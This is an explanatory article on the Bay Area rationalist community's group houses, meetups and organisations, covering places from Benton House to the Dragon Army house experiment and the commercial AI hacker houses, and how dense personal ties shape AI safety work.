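# Bay Area rationalist social life: group houses, meetups, rituals and their effect on AI safety work

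## Who the rationalists are and how their social life is organised

The rationalists are a community that formed around LessWrong, an online forum about how to think well, and the essays of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They share only a name with the philosophical school of Descartes. Groups of them meet in cities around the world, but the community's centre is in Berkeley and Oakland, across the bay from San Francisco. Many members there live in group houses (homes shared by unrelated adults who chose each other for common interests), go to the same parties and ceremonies, date one another and work for the same few organisations.

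Much of that work concerns AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Many rationalists think AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They argued this years before ChatGPT. Cade Metz reported in The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) that their influence has since spread through Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reported long-standing complaints about the community, including claims of sexual harassment in group houses and an interest in eugenics and race science.

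### From essays to a settled population

According to *history of less wrong*, an entry in the forum's own wiki, Yudkowsky first tried to teach people to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. When that failed, he withdrew to do AI safety research directly. He made less progress than he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he believed the research required. He hoped to create a lasting culture that would let him return to research while he continued to find and train new researchers. This is the community's account of its own origin and is probably tidier than the events were, but it helps explain why a forum about clear thinking produced so many people who work on AI.

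The essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky posted daily for long stretches, and readers called these series the Sequences. In February 2009 he used them as the initial content for LessWrong, which began accepting posts from users on 5 March, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serialised novel of 660,000 words in which Harry studies magic by experiment. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 22% of those who answered the question had found the forum through the novel, more than through any other route.

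Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta, told Metz that she followed that route, beginning the novel at 14. She spent the summer of 2024 in Berkeley on the Machine Learning Alignment and Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains newcomers to AI safety. She said that gatherings of this kind now matter more than academia for getting into the field.

Readers began to meet in person soon after the forum opened. Group houses appeared in New York and Boston as well as around the Bay, and local groups formed in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a writer and longtime member of the community, calls Benton House the first rationalist group house and says it was meant to recruit talented young rationalists. Brennan also describes Yudkowsky as distant from the community's organisers from Benton House to the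 present day, so the culture he had hoped for grew mostly under other people's management.

*A Brief History of LessWrong*, which the site's team wrote in 2019, says the forum declined steadily in 2015 and 2016. A group under Oliver Habryka then took over and relaunched it with full-time developers in place of volunteers. Habryka now heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both LessWrong, the community's main website, and Lighthaven, a converted Berkeley hotel that is the community's main meeting place.

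| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Yudkowsky and Hanson start Overcoming Bias. |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong. |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky introduces the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel. |
| 2013 | A group house in Oakland hosts the first international effective altruism summit. |
| 2015–16 | Activity on LessWrong falls; some users declare it dead. |
| 2017 | Habryka's team relaunches LessWrong. In Berkeley, residents of four neighbouring group houses look for tenants to extend the cluster. |
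| About 2022 | Lightcone buys the hotel that becomes Lighthaven. |
| 2023 | Board members with ties to the rationalist and effective altruism movements briefly remove Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. A jury convicts Sam Bankman-Fried, a major funder of both movements, of fraud. |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, becomes Coefficient Giving. |
| 2026 | Organisers plan autumn meetups in more than 180 cities. |

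### The organisations around the forum

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the nonprofit through which Yudkowsky pursued AI safety. It began elsewhere as the Singularity Institute and later moved to Berkeley. For years it was an obvious place to work, or hope to work, for people who had started worrying about AI after reading his essays.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in Berkeley, runs workshops on reasoning. Its staff mostly test new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time. According to Brennan, they kept a technique if participants seemed happier and better off for it. Brennan also says CFAR has at times blurred the lines between developing a curriculum, managing staff and giving therapy.

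Effective altruism (EA) is a separate movement, though many rationalists also call themselves effective altruists. Its members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and many have concluded that protecting humanity from AI is the best use of their money or careers. Many others work on global health or animal welfare and have little interest in the Sequences.

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, grew up alongside EA and mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of several causes it funds. The other donor often named is Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, who is associated with a smaller grant-maker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

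### How many people this involves

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex), is probably the community's most widely read author after Yudkowsky. In 2017 he described the Bay Area scene as "a few hundred interesting people who hang out together and cooperate on various projects". Nobody keeps a membership list, and the later figures count attendance at events. Metz reported that hundreds come each December to the winter solstice celebration in Berkeley or Oakland. In October 2026 a few hundred people came to The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes it as a mix of researchers, lab executives, activists, funders, politicians and journalists. Many of those guests would not call themselves rationalists, so the conference is better evidence of the scene's reach than of its size.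 A few hundred is still a fair estimate for the core, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

The readership is far larger. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports answers from 5,975 readers of Alexander's blog. The blog's meetups now have a coordinator, who signs himself Skyler. His *Meetups Everywhere 2026* (2026) lists gatherings in more than 180 cities and invites even readers who have never agreed with Alexander. Most people who answer the survey or attend a meetup have no connection to a Berkeley group house.

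LessWrong's own census is a poor measure of growth or decline. It drew 3,083 responses in 2016, about 300 in 2017, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. The 2017 drop is too steep to be explained by members leaving, and the organiser attributed part of the 2024 drop to advertising the census less. The census does give a rough portrait of those who answer. In 2024 their average age was 32, about 92% gave their sex at birth as male, half lived in the United States, and half worked or studied in computing, including 15% of all respondents who were in AI. Only 19% lived with roommates, and 20% preferred polyamory (having several romantic partners with everyone's knowledge), while 55% preferred monogamy. These figures suggest that the forum's users worldwide live in fairly ordinary arrangements.

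*2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) nevertheless calls its demographic data "our best view" of who belongs. *Surveys*, the forum's index of such polls, lists that census but not its results, so the 2024 figures remain the most recent.

### Ties with several strands

Sociologists call a relationship multiplex when two people are connected in several ways at once. If two colleagues also share a house, and one of them used to date the other's best friend, whatever happens in one part of the relationship affects the rest. A colleague who has seen how somebody behaves at home may trust them at work without asking for references. A quarrel over rent can also reach the office, and a person who wants to leave a job may have to weigh the loss of a home and a circle of friends.

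Alexander's blog gives a mild example. In *Open Thread 428*, one of his weekly notices from April 2026, he added cities to the spring meetup list and announced that he would help evaluate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also passed on a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, which expected to give away more than $100 million that year, and advertised a friend's dating-photo business to repay a favour. None of this is improper, but it shows him acting as a host, a grant evaluator and a friend returning a favour in the same post.

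Unlike multiplexity, which describes a single relationship, density is the share of all possible pairs of people in a group who know each other. A scene of 300 people contains 44,850 possible pairs, many more than its members could keep up, while a house of eight contains 28. Shared houses and regular events are therefore a large part of what turns a readership into a network, because they put small sets of people in daily contact and then let those sets mix.

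In the Bay Area rationalist community, people who already share unusual ideas move close to one another and meet often. Many members therefore know one another, often in several roles at once, such as friend, housemate and colleague. These ties let them find colleagues, raise money and start organisations quickly, because much of the vetting has already happened socially. The same ties also mean that people make decisions about money or jobs in which they have a personal interest, that outsiders find the circles hard to enter, and that victims find harm hard to report or escape.

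The social life could have had less effect on AI safety work than it appears to. People who agree that AI may destroy humanity would probably cooperate to some extent even if they lived in different cities, and effective altruists in Oxford and London built organisations too. Shared convictions may have led people both to live together and to cooperate quickly, so fast cooperation among housemates does not prove that the housing caused it. The case that the social life itself had an effect is strongest where someone can identify a particular introduction or loan, or a job offer that came through a personal tie and would probably not have come otherwise.

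The downsides also fall unevenly, and much depends on what a person could fall back on if they left. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of troubled groups inside and outside the community, told Brennan that people often leave the same organisation with very different experiences. She thinks a major difference is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Someone with savings and friends elsewhere can treat a multiplex tie as a convenience. A newcomer with neither, in a region with high rents, can depend on it for most of what they have. Brennan advises readers to keep work, housing and therapy separate and to have several friends who are not rationalists.

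### What the evidence is worth

Most of what outsiders can learn about rationalist social life comes from its members. They write long first-person posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and others dispute them in the comments, sometimes for hundreds of replies. Journalists add interviews and property or court records, and the organisations occasionally publish statements. Members write an unusual amount for such a small group, because they like to write and regard public argument as a virtue. As a result, the most fluent writers have the most influence on how people remember events.

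Brennan's article shows both the benefit and the drawback of writing as an insider. Brennan spoke to ten people with links to several high-demand groups, meaning groups that ask for much of their members' time, loyalty and private life. Brennan discloses that the interviewees included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Because of these ties, they spoke with a candour that members of a community often hostile to outsiders would be unlikely to offer a stranger. Brennan judges the community as a whole "remarkably functional", and is better placed than a visitor to know whether this is true, but also has more reason to want it to be.

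Outside reporters can have trouble getting access. Habryka refused The New York Times a tour of Lighthaven, and much of The Curve ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets attendees repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. Reporters who do get access may still write accounts that their subjects dispute. After *Harper's* published an article on Bay Area AI culture, Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 422*, in February 2026, that it was "basically fine". However, he objected to the claim that rationalists want to discard all existing ways of gaining knowledge, which he had emphatically denied to the magazine's fact-checker. He also objected to the reporter's description of his dinner companions as "acolytes", saying they were friends and, in one case, his wife. The two also disagreed about whom he had been addressing when he muttered about crackers. Alexander supposed it was his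 two-year-old, but the reporter remembered it differently.

Witnesses also select themselves. The people who write are those who had a bad time and can bear to describe it, and those who want to defend their friends, while people who drifted away without strong feelings leave almost no record. Painful accounts can establish that certain things happened to certain people, but the posts give very little indication of how often such things happen.

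No one has assembled a good comparison group for judging whether rationalists are unusually dysfunctional. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", because abuse and even murder occur everywhere but draw more attention when they come with an elaborate philosophical justification. Testing this would require comparing rates of harassment, breakdown and abusive workplaces among rationalists with the rates among people of similar age, income and housing, such as young technology workers in shared homes in San Francisco. Without those figures, claims that the community is unusually harmful, or merely unusually visible, rest largely on impressions.

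## How a rationalist group house works

Most rationalist group houses are ordinary rented homes, typically with three to five residents in their twenties or early thirties, though some hold nine or more. Residents share the kitchen and living room and have private bedrooms, sometimes shared with a partner. These houses differ from live-in workplaces such as the headquarters of Leverage Research, whose researchers all lived together, according to Brennan, and from Dragon Army, a Berkeley house whose residents agreed to follow a commander.

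Rent is a large part of why rationalists share houses. In July 2017 Scott Alexander advertised three Berkeley houses with three to five bedrooms each, for $3,100 to $5,500 a month. Split evenly, the rent came to between $1,030 and $1,100 per bedroom. By the summer of 2022 a single room within fifteen minutes' walk of downtown Berkeley usually cost $1,600 to $1,800, and a place in a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200. The two years are only roughly comparable, because the 2017 houses were old and in a different part of the city. In 2022, sharing a bedroom saved at least $400 a month, which helps explain why young newcomers often did it.

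The other reason is company. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, started a Berkeley house called The Bailey in about 2015. She had enjoyed living in a dorm, and her ideal was private homes around a common space where people could go to see others. Her experiences in ordinary group houses were mixed, but she loved rationalist ones because the people tended to be odd in ways that suited her.

Residents vary in how strongly they want to live in a group house. Some want to share a house permanently, and others only until they find a partner. Some cannot afford to live alone and would rather share with rationalists than with strangers, and a few are not rationalists but are dating one. Many stay for only a few months to a year.

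### Finding a house and housemates

In *Tips for Starting Group Houses*, a founder of Zendo, another Berkeley house, described how to get a lease. The group first has to agree on what it wants, because someone who wants a beautiful house and someone who wants a cheap one will block each other's choices. The founder thought most attempts at shared living failed at this point. Everyone then fills in a standard rental application and gets a credit report, so the group can hand over a complete file at the viewing.

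House hunters had to act fast because good places in Berkeley could be rented within a day. Zendo's founder called within an hour of the listing and got the house, even though a rival offered a down payment on the spot. The rooms cost $200 to $300 a month less than similar ones nearby. That saving came from a fast, well-prepared search, so it doesn't measure how much group living saves.

Residents of a group house choose who joins them. Grace began The Bailey by inviting people from a list of those she most wanted to live with. In *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe* (2017), Alicorn described a four-bedroom house where one spouse could pay the whole rent, so the couple could choose housemates for their company or help with childcare, even if those people had no money. In *Better Living Through Group Chemistry* (2024), Ruiz and You found a more formal method among Bay Area group houses in general.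 In some houses, a candidate sublets a room for up to a few months, and the residents then vote on whether to offer a permanent place.

Most rooms change hands through friends. Philippon, Czynski and Screwtape (2024), in *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay Area June 2025*, refer newcomers to an online housing board and a spreadsheet, but they think asking people in the Bay works best. A friend's recommendation gives residents some protection against a bad housemate, but relying on recommendations makes it harder for strangers to join the community by moving into a house. They compiled the index partly because they think the community has an "entry problem", with many listed groups defunct and much of the conversation now on private servers.

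### Chores, money and guests

Rationalists have written at length about housework. In *Rationalist households*, a discussion of what houses in London could learn from earlier ones, a member of one house recommended an app for tracking debts, a shared spreadsheet for groceries, and whiteboards for people who come and go at different hours. For about seven months, the house had also used a web app that distributed chores through a market. Unlike a fixed schedule, which gives everyone a turn at every job, a market should let each person take the jobs they mind least. This account comes from a happy user in the household that wrote the software, and it doesn't show how the system would work among people who disliked it.

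Another contributor to *Rationalist households* preferred to pay a cleaner to avoid arguments about whose turn it was. According to the same discussion, residents of houses with three people or fewer tend to go out for entertainment instead of spending time with each other. Houses can grow to about twelve people with simple aids such as a chore wheel, as long as anyone may ask anyone else to help with a job.

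Zendo's residents paid for a housekeeper and a hot tub. The hot tub cost more than estimated, so its organiser asked each person the most they would spend and finished the project within those limits. The organiser also suggested voluntary contributions for extras, since a house can stall if everyone must pay the same for something only some want. Some of these habits are common outside the community too. Ruiz and You found Bay Area houses with chore points and leaderboards, and others with compulsory meetings and written minutes.

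Guests raise a harder problem, because a bad guest affects everyone. Alicorn wanted a rule that would let a resident's brother sleep on the couch without a dozen people's approval, but would also let the house expel a "missing stair", a person whose bad behaviour everybody knows about and works around. People who use *Bay Area Rationalist Housing*, an online form for offering or seeking rooms and couches, also lose some privacy, because other users can see their responses.

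### Dinners, visitors and the end of a house

At The Bailey, residents often stopped work to eat together and talked about gossip, AI and the latest plans for improving the world. In another house, where everyone was a rationalist, topics related to effective altruism came up relatively rarely, according to a commenter on *The EA case for an EA group house*. A house with a large living room can easily host events. In 2022 two Berkeley houses of effective altruists, the Lodge and the Burrow, held monthly dinners open to newcomers, and other houses held parties by invitation.

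Such dinners can help newcomers make friends, find a spare room and hear about jobs, and they regularly bring colleagues and strangers into the residents' home. Some housemates also work in the same field. A funder, for example, once shared a house with two AI researchers.

Houses end easily because the residents usually rent. When someone takes a job in another city or moves in with a partner, the rest either find a replacement or let the lease go. Ending a house would be much harder if the residents had bought it together. Co-owners need a contract that covers who buys out a departing member, and a breakup among five owners could resemble a divorce. Two friends nearly bought a house to share with tenants but gave up when one of them accepted a job elsewhere.

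Members disagree about how often quarrels close houses. One commenter claimed that conflict breaks up about half of rationalist houses, and a Bay Area resident strongly disagreed, but neither gave a count. In the resident's experience, a quarrel more often leads one person to move out, and many houses close amicably because young single people's lives change. Disagreements over Covid-19 precautions did split some houses.

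Cheap rent can keep people living together when they ought to separate. At Decision Tree, a Bay Area house with subsidised rent, some residents could not afford to move out, though housemates with more money would have separated. Having somewhere else to go therefore matters even in a house where nobody intends any harm.

### Benton House

Benton House took its name from a street in Santa Clara, at the southern end of the Bay. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, housed visiting fellows there. Alicorn remembered it as proof that 20 rationalists could live together, though with more bunk beds than most adults would like. Several residents let the others borrow their cars.

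Mike Blume arrived at the house depressed, lonely and unemployed. He told Brennan that living there greatly improved his mood and productivity because he believed the house was doing something important. On tired mornings he reminded himself that the "lightcone", rationalist slang for the future of the observable universe, depended on his getting up and learning to program. He said that nobody can live that way forever without burning out. Blume is now a programmer who donates to charities working on AI safety and global health.

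Brennan asked former members of several groups what they did each day. People from groups that had turned out well, such as Benton House, described learning to drive, getting a first programming job, writing LessWrong posts and helping someone immigrate. One recalled scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Members also played calibration games, which test whether people's confidence matches how often they are right, and a version of the quiz show *Family Feud*.

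Brennan regards Benton House as a high-demand group that nevertheless worked, and credits its success to the practical skills its members gained. Brennan thinks rationalist groups do better when their activities have results in the outside world, and worse when members spend hours analysing one another. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews given many years later, and those who flourished may remember the house more warmly than those who left early. Brennan also heard that the early community helped struggling members more than the later one does, and that its successful members then "pulled the ladder up behind them", but is unsure whether this is true.

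The visiting fellows also gained contacts, and one wrote after a stay that being part of the network would make it easier to help reduce existential risk. The institute planned to leave Benton Street at the end of November 2010 and move the programme to Berkeley. In *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, a reader planning a trip for January 2011 asked where the house had gone and whether it welcomed random visitors. The programme had only temporary arrangements at the time.

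### Ward Street and the planned neighbourhood

By 2017 four rationalist houses, including The Bailey, stood close together on Ward Street in Berkeley. Grace and others wanted to extend the cluster, and Alexander announced on his blog that they had first claim on four more houses with the same landlord, three next to the cluster and one a few blocks away. These had 19 or 20 bedrooms in total. Readers could rent a whole house or a single room, and Grace offered to match people who had no group.

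This invitation was open to more people than most house vacancies, since Alexander's readers could apply even if they knew nobody in Berkeley. He warned that the houses were old and the Bay's prices were terrible. He also said that some people had found the community life-changing, while others had found it disappointing and hard to enter. He hoped that living on the street would make entry easier, but didn't guarantee it.

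Alicorn had already pointed out that a few departures can undo this kind of community if no sympathetic owner controls the houses on the street. The landlord on Ward Street could rent the next vacancy to anyone, so residents had to keep finding rationalists who wanted to move at the right moment.

Little is recorded about what followed. *The SF Bay Area*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, includes an advertisement that described Ward Street as fast becoming the centre of the Berkeley scene and offered a three-bedroom house there for $4,100 a month, or nearly $1,370 a room. The entry's editors warned that Covid-19 had led many people to move and that the description might be out of date. The index that Philippon and colleagues compiled does not include Ward Street, but it lists gatherings and organisations, not individual homes. The cluster may have dispersed, or its residents may have stopped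 advertising.

### Families with children

Children make a group house harder to keep going because they need the spare rooms. Alicorn calculated that giving three children their own bedrooms would leave no space for housemates, just when housemates were most useful. An adult who lives in the house can watch a baby while a parent eats or goes to the bathroom. A friend who lives ten minutes' drive away cannot do much about either. But many people who would be good neighbours reasonably do not want to live with a small child.

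Alicorn's solution was a *Baugruppe*, German for a group that builds housing together, though Alicorn used the word for something between a street of friends and a dormitory. The building would house ten to twenty adults with a range of incomes, and families would have their own units, close enough for children to move between them. Dozens of readers expressed interest, but many lived abroad or wanted it anywhere except the Bay Area. One commenter passed on a warning from a book about founding such communities that many people change their minds when they have to pay.

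The law was another possible obstacle. A commenter who had spent a while trying to build shared housing argued that the federal Fair Housing Act would prevent organisers from choosing who bought or rented separate units. Others replied that non-rationalists are not a protected class under the act, and that choosing housemates within a single household is a different matter. The discussion did not settle the question.

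Some groups reached a similar result without building anything. At Godric's Hollow, a four-unit building, rationalists took over one apartment after another. The landlord knew some of them and was a fan of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, an advantage other groups would struggle to reproduce. Another house, Event Horizon, was expanding in the same way in 2017.

Refused invitations, as well as distance, can separate parents from their friends. A parent in the same discussion found that only some friends stayed close after the children arrived, because people without children stop sending invitations after about a dozen refusals. The parent advised visiting at nine in the evening, when the children are asleep. Another commenter's circle of seven or eight couples kept up a monthly gathering by letting parents bring their children and keep them up late.

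Other Bay Area group houses face the same change. Phil Levin co-founded Radish, a compound of six buildings in Oakland that is open to people well beyond the rationalist community. He told Ruiz and You that many residents now want to start families while keeping what they like about group living. Another organiser pointed to families who had bought neighbouring houses and taken down the fences between their gardens.

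### Houses in 2025 and 2026, and the AI "hacker houses"

No public directory gives the number of rationalist houses in Berkeley and Oakland. Ruiz and You mention a spreadsheet of 50 houses, but it covers the wider Bay Area scene. The houses are still active enough that in 2025 one organiser set up a form that sends visitors' dates to the managers of Berkeley group houses. The interiors also have a recognisable style. In October 2025 a reading group at Lighthaven discussed a guide to rationalist decorating that recommended very bright bulbs and particular brands of air purifier. A network engineer who attended said in M-Chronicle's *The Church of AI* that he loved visiting rationalist houses because the lighting was good.

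Some hosting has moved out of private homes. The open gatherings that Philippon and colleagues list include restaurant dinners, a brunch at a Thai temple and the reading group at Lighthaven. The only private home they identify as a venue is David Friedman's in San Jose. Lighthaven also houses people temporarily. In July 2026, nearly 60 video creators lived there rent-free for a programme on communicating AI risk, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. Anyone who didn't post a video every day had to leave. Lighthaven resembles the converted hotel that Alicorn once suggested for families, but its guests come for events and short programmes.

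Commercial "hacker houses" for people in AI are separate from rationalist group houses. The New York Times' *The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side* (2026) identified at least ten group houses that technology executives run for profit. Rooms can cost $10,000 a month, about nine times the price of a room in the houses that Alexander advertised in 2017, and some houses have waiting lists of more than 40 people. Tenants pay largely for access to founders, investors and engineers. One former resident of AGI House, the best-known example, said she met AI executives there whom she probably would not have met otherwise.

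AGI House is an eight-bedroom mansion in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, named after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match human abilities. Police have logged 37 incidents there since 2022, at least 17 of them complaints about large parties and events. In December 2025 a woman told police that a male resident had pressured her to have sex and that she had climbed over a gate to escape. Callers also asked officers to check on someone's welfare at least four times that year. These are reports and allegations, not court findings. Rocky Yu, the venture capitalist who manages the house, told The New York Times that he was unaware of any police reports. He has claimed in court documents that he tried to curb the partying.

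Rationalist houses differ from hacker houses such as AGI House mainly in who runs them and why. Residents of a rationalist house usually choose one another for shared ideas and split the rent, while the operator of a hacker house fills rooms and holds events as a business. The two are easy to confuse because both attract people who talk about advanced AI and the future of humanity, and both have had residents who worked at OpenAI.

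Living together can also go wrong when no operator is selling rooms and events. Brennan describes cycles of abuse in some of the research groups at Leverage. The 37 incidents concern a single mansion, and without a comparable count for rationalist houses, we can't tell which kind of house is safer.

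## Dragon Army: a group house run by a commander

In 2017 Duncan Sabien, the curriculum director at CFAR, proposed a group house in Berkeley that he would run. Ordinary rationalist houses have nobody in charge, but residents of this one would follow him as "commander" for six months, keep a strict schedule and attempt projects that housemates rarely attempt together. About ten people joined, and the experiment ran from the autumn of 2017 to the spring of 2018.

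Sabien posted a draft charter on LessWrong before anyone moved in, and readers argued about it at length. Afterwards, Sabien (2018) graded the house in *Dragon Army Retrospective* and listed what he would have done differently. The plan, the predictions and the outcome are all on record, which is rare for a group house.

### The charter

Sabien thought the existing houses achieved too little. When residents grew or finished something ambitious, they mostly did so at work or alone, and many residents were still lonely. He counted twenty or thirty houses with relaxed rules and none with demanding ones, and argued that somebody should test the alternative. He would consider Dragon Army a success only if its members' results, individually and together, were at least three times better than those of other group houses.

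Sabien took the name from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which children train for war in mock battles. According to the fan encyclopedia entry *Dragon Army* on Fandom, the commander Ender Wiggin receives an inexperienced army and splits it into five units of eight instead of the usual four of ten, so that more units can act independently. The army wins every battle. One reader objected that Sabien's plan sounded more like a rival army in the book, whose soldiers simply obeyed one or two good commanders. Sabien replied that he had stressed the authoritarian parts because they were the most likely to put people off. He also joked that the house was the "fascist/authoritarian take on rationalist housing", so that nobody would misunderstand what they were joining.

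As commander, Sabien would interview applicants, manage who joined and left, and make decisions when the group was deadlocked or short of time. A first officer would help the members reach agreement on their standards, and everyone else would be equal. Each member would owe the house about 90 hours a month, and Sabien could dictate how they spent about 15 of those, even over their objections.

Members would also try at least one new house rule a week. A proposal needed more than 60% in favour, less than 20% against and no veto. Sabien's early ideas included a house salute and a rule that when someone asked for help, the person standing nearest had to help or say no aloud.

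| Weekly commitment | First eight weeks | Second eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise as a whole group | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Dinner and a review of the week | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Study in small groups | 1.5 hours | none |
| Structured conversations in small groups or pairs | 3.5 hours | 2 hours |
| One-to-one meetings with the commander | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Chores | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
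| Projects | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 hours |
| Total, by Sabien's count | 16 hours | 13 hours |

Sixteen hours a week is about 70 hours a month, 20 short of 90. Weekend activities and the retreats Sabien planned to hold every six to ten weeks would have made up some of the difference.

The code of conduct had eight rules, which Sabien did not intend to change during the first eight weeks. The first was that members should protect themselves, even if that meant leaving. They were also supposed to assume good faith, raise problems early and take responsibility for their own emotional reactions. Members could doubt an activity, but they had to give it full effort and save their criticism for a scheduled review.

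Rooms would cost about $1,100 a month, or about $350 a person for those sleeping four to a room. Every participant would sign an agreement to move in that took effect only if at least seven others signed it too. The commitment would last six months, but most leases ran for a year. Anyone who left early would have to keep paying rent until they found a replacement the house accepted, or the house had turned down three suitable candidates.

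### Why Sabien wanted binding commitments

Sabien believed that new efforts usually become unpleasant before they become rewarding. A child who starts the piano enjoys the novelty, then hits a long stretch of dull practice, and often quits before playing well enough to enjoy it. If people can reconsider every day, they will eventually quit on a bad day. Sabien wanted members to commit in advance and leave only if things went badly wrong. He also wanted fixed ways to make up for small failures, like the push-ups that latecomers do at some martial arts schools, so that everyone could then drop the matter.

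He valued reliability highly. At CFAR he told colleagues that he could not rely on someone who was 95% reliable, because CFAR ran more than 20 workshops and could not let one of them collapse. Small scheduling conflicts also seemed to call for a leader. About 20 people spent a trial weekend of about 64 hours under his direction and could not find a time of day when all of them could exercise, even though each was willing to make sacrifices. Making attendance at a fixed time a condition of living in the house would solve the problem.

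After the six months, Sabien put the argument in terms of the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory in which each hunter can either hunt a stag with the others or catch rabbits alone. In his version, ten hunters share whatever they catch. Hunting stag costs each hunter 5 points and a stag is worth 100, so if all ten take part, each receives 10 and ends up 5 ahead. Hunting rabbits costs 1 point and brings in 3, so if everyone does that, each ends up 2 ahead. But if even one person hunts rabbits while the rest hunt stag, the stag escapes, and the group spends 46 points to catch rabbits worth 3.

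All ten do best by hunting the stag together, but each should try it only if they are confident in the other nine. Suppose, for simplicity, that hunters keep their own rabbits, so hunting rabbits always earns 2. Hunting stag earns 5 if everybody takes part and loses 5 if anybody doesn't, so it is the better bet only when the chance that all nine others take part is above 70%. If the nine decide independently, each must be about 96% likely to take part. Under Sabien's rule, where the group shares the rabbits too, the figure falls to about 91%. In either case, ten people who are each 90% reliable should hunt rabbits.

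A binding commitment helps because it makes people more confident in one another. The agreement did this by taking effect only with seven other signatures, so nobody had to move in and then hope others would join. Sabien regretted not explaining stag hunts to the members from the start, and guessed that doing so would have roughly doubled the group's power.

One commenter doubted that the model fits life in a shared house. If one person keeps the bathroom sink clean, everyone gets a somewhat cleaner sink, and the others may be happiest if that person does all the work. Another commenter replied with the example of a house event that everyone has agreed to treat as important. Someone cancels other plans to be there on time, finds that several housemates are late or missing, and wishes they had kept those plans.

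Both situations occur in real houses, and they need different remedies. When people are willing to attend as long as the others do, they need only a promise they can believe. But someone who would rather let others clean the sink will still be tempted after everyone has promised, so the house needs a penalty that matters to that person. Sabien's push-ups could show good faith among people who already wanted to take part, but they were a weak way to make anyone else do so.

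### The objections

Scott Alexander noticed that readers on LessWrong mostly offered constructive criticism, while those on Tumblr mostly expressed horror. In what he called a third thought, he wrote that the house was "a very bad idea" and that people could forcefully urge Sabien to change it or urge others not to join, even if the changes sank the project. He also thought Sabien should stop denying that it was a cult and openly propose using cults' techniques to help people live by their own values. In a fourth thought he backed away from his concern, though not necessarily completely.

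Much of the criticism concerned how much the commander could judge members' thoughts and feelings. One reader pointed out that military boot camps demand obedience but do not normally require recruits to think a certain way, whereas Sabien's code asked for good faith and support. Another expected to hide broken rules, feel guilty and eventually wreck every friendship in such a house, having reacted that way to authority before.

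Sabien replied that the duty to protect oneself overrode the duty to be supportive, and that the house would give people ways to recover from mistakes. He also argued that his power was limited because members would leave if they saw no benefit after about six months. He did not promise to step down after a year, but he wanted to put that question to the group after the first six months.

One reader raised a more practical objection to the rules for leaving. An expelled member could lose friends and still owe rent on a house where they could not bear to live. They would also have to find someone to take their place in the group that had just expelled them. The reader first wrote to Sabien privately, and he asked them to post the criticism publicly. He thanked them and promised to think about it.

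Another reader wanted members to have regular meetings with somebody other than Sabien, in case they had a problem with him. Sabien suggested that each member check in with an outside adviser every week or two, and several people volunteered. Someone then argued that advisers would be useful only if they had some kind of veto, such as the right to call a meeting away from the house and bring in a lawyer or doctor. Sabien asked the volunteers for their contact details, but he did not mention outside advisers in his retrospective.

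Some critics worried that Sabien would have too little power. The reader who proposed the separate meetings expected someone to start breaking commitments within three months, probably through disorganisation rather than malice. Sabien would then have no legal way to enforce the rules, and the others would lose confidence in him. The reader gave this sequence about a 60% chance, and separately gave a one-in-four chance of a failure dramatic enough to embarrass the wider community.

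### Mowshowitz's forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who had helped run weekly meetups in New York, went through the charter almost line by line. He supported the experiment because he thought somebody needed to try it and nobody else would. He found authority less alarming when people accepted it voluntarily and could leave. He compared Sabien's role to that of a martial arts teacher whose students obey him during class.

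He disliked Sabien's references to *Fight Club*, in which Tyler Durden builds a violent underground movement, because Durden is not someone to imitate. The rule about taking responsibility for emotional reactions also disturbed him. As written, it meant that members shouldn't blame others for their feelings, but he feared it could turn into an order to have the "correct" feelings. He wanted a fixed end date, no more than two years away. He also opposed letting members pay each other to do chores or push-ups, because that would undo the bonding these were meant to create.

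Mowshowitz thought the demand for near-perfect reliability was unrealistic. Someone who attends 99.9% of weekly meetings misses about one every twenty years. He recommended plans that could survive one person's failure, though he agreed that members should separate firm promises from vague intentions. He found plans with friends in the Bay Area so unreliable that he could understand why Sabien had overreacted.

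His main criticism was that the house would spend too much time on self-improvement. Even in the second eight weeks, less than a quarter of the scheduled hours went to projects. He thought people improve because they need a skill to accomplish something, so the members should choose their projects before moving in and set tests to show whether they had learned anything. Brennan later found a similar pattern in other rationalist groups, which did better when their work had results in the outside world.

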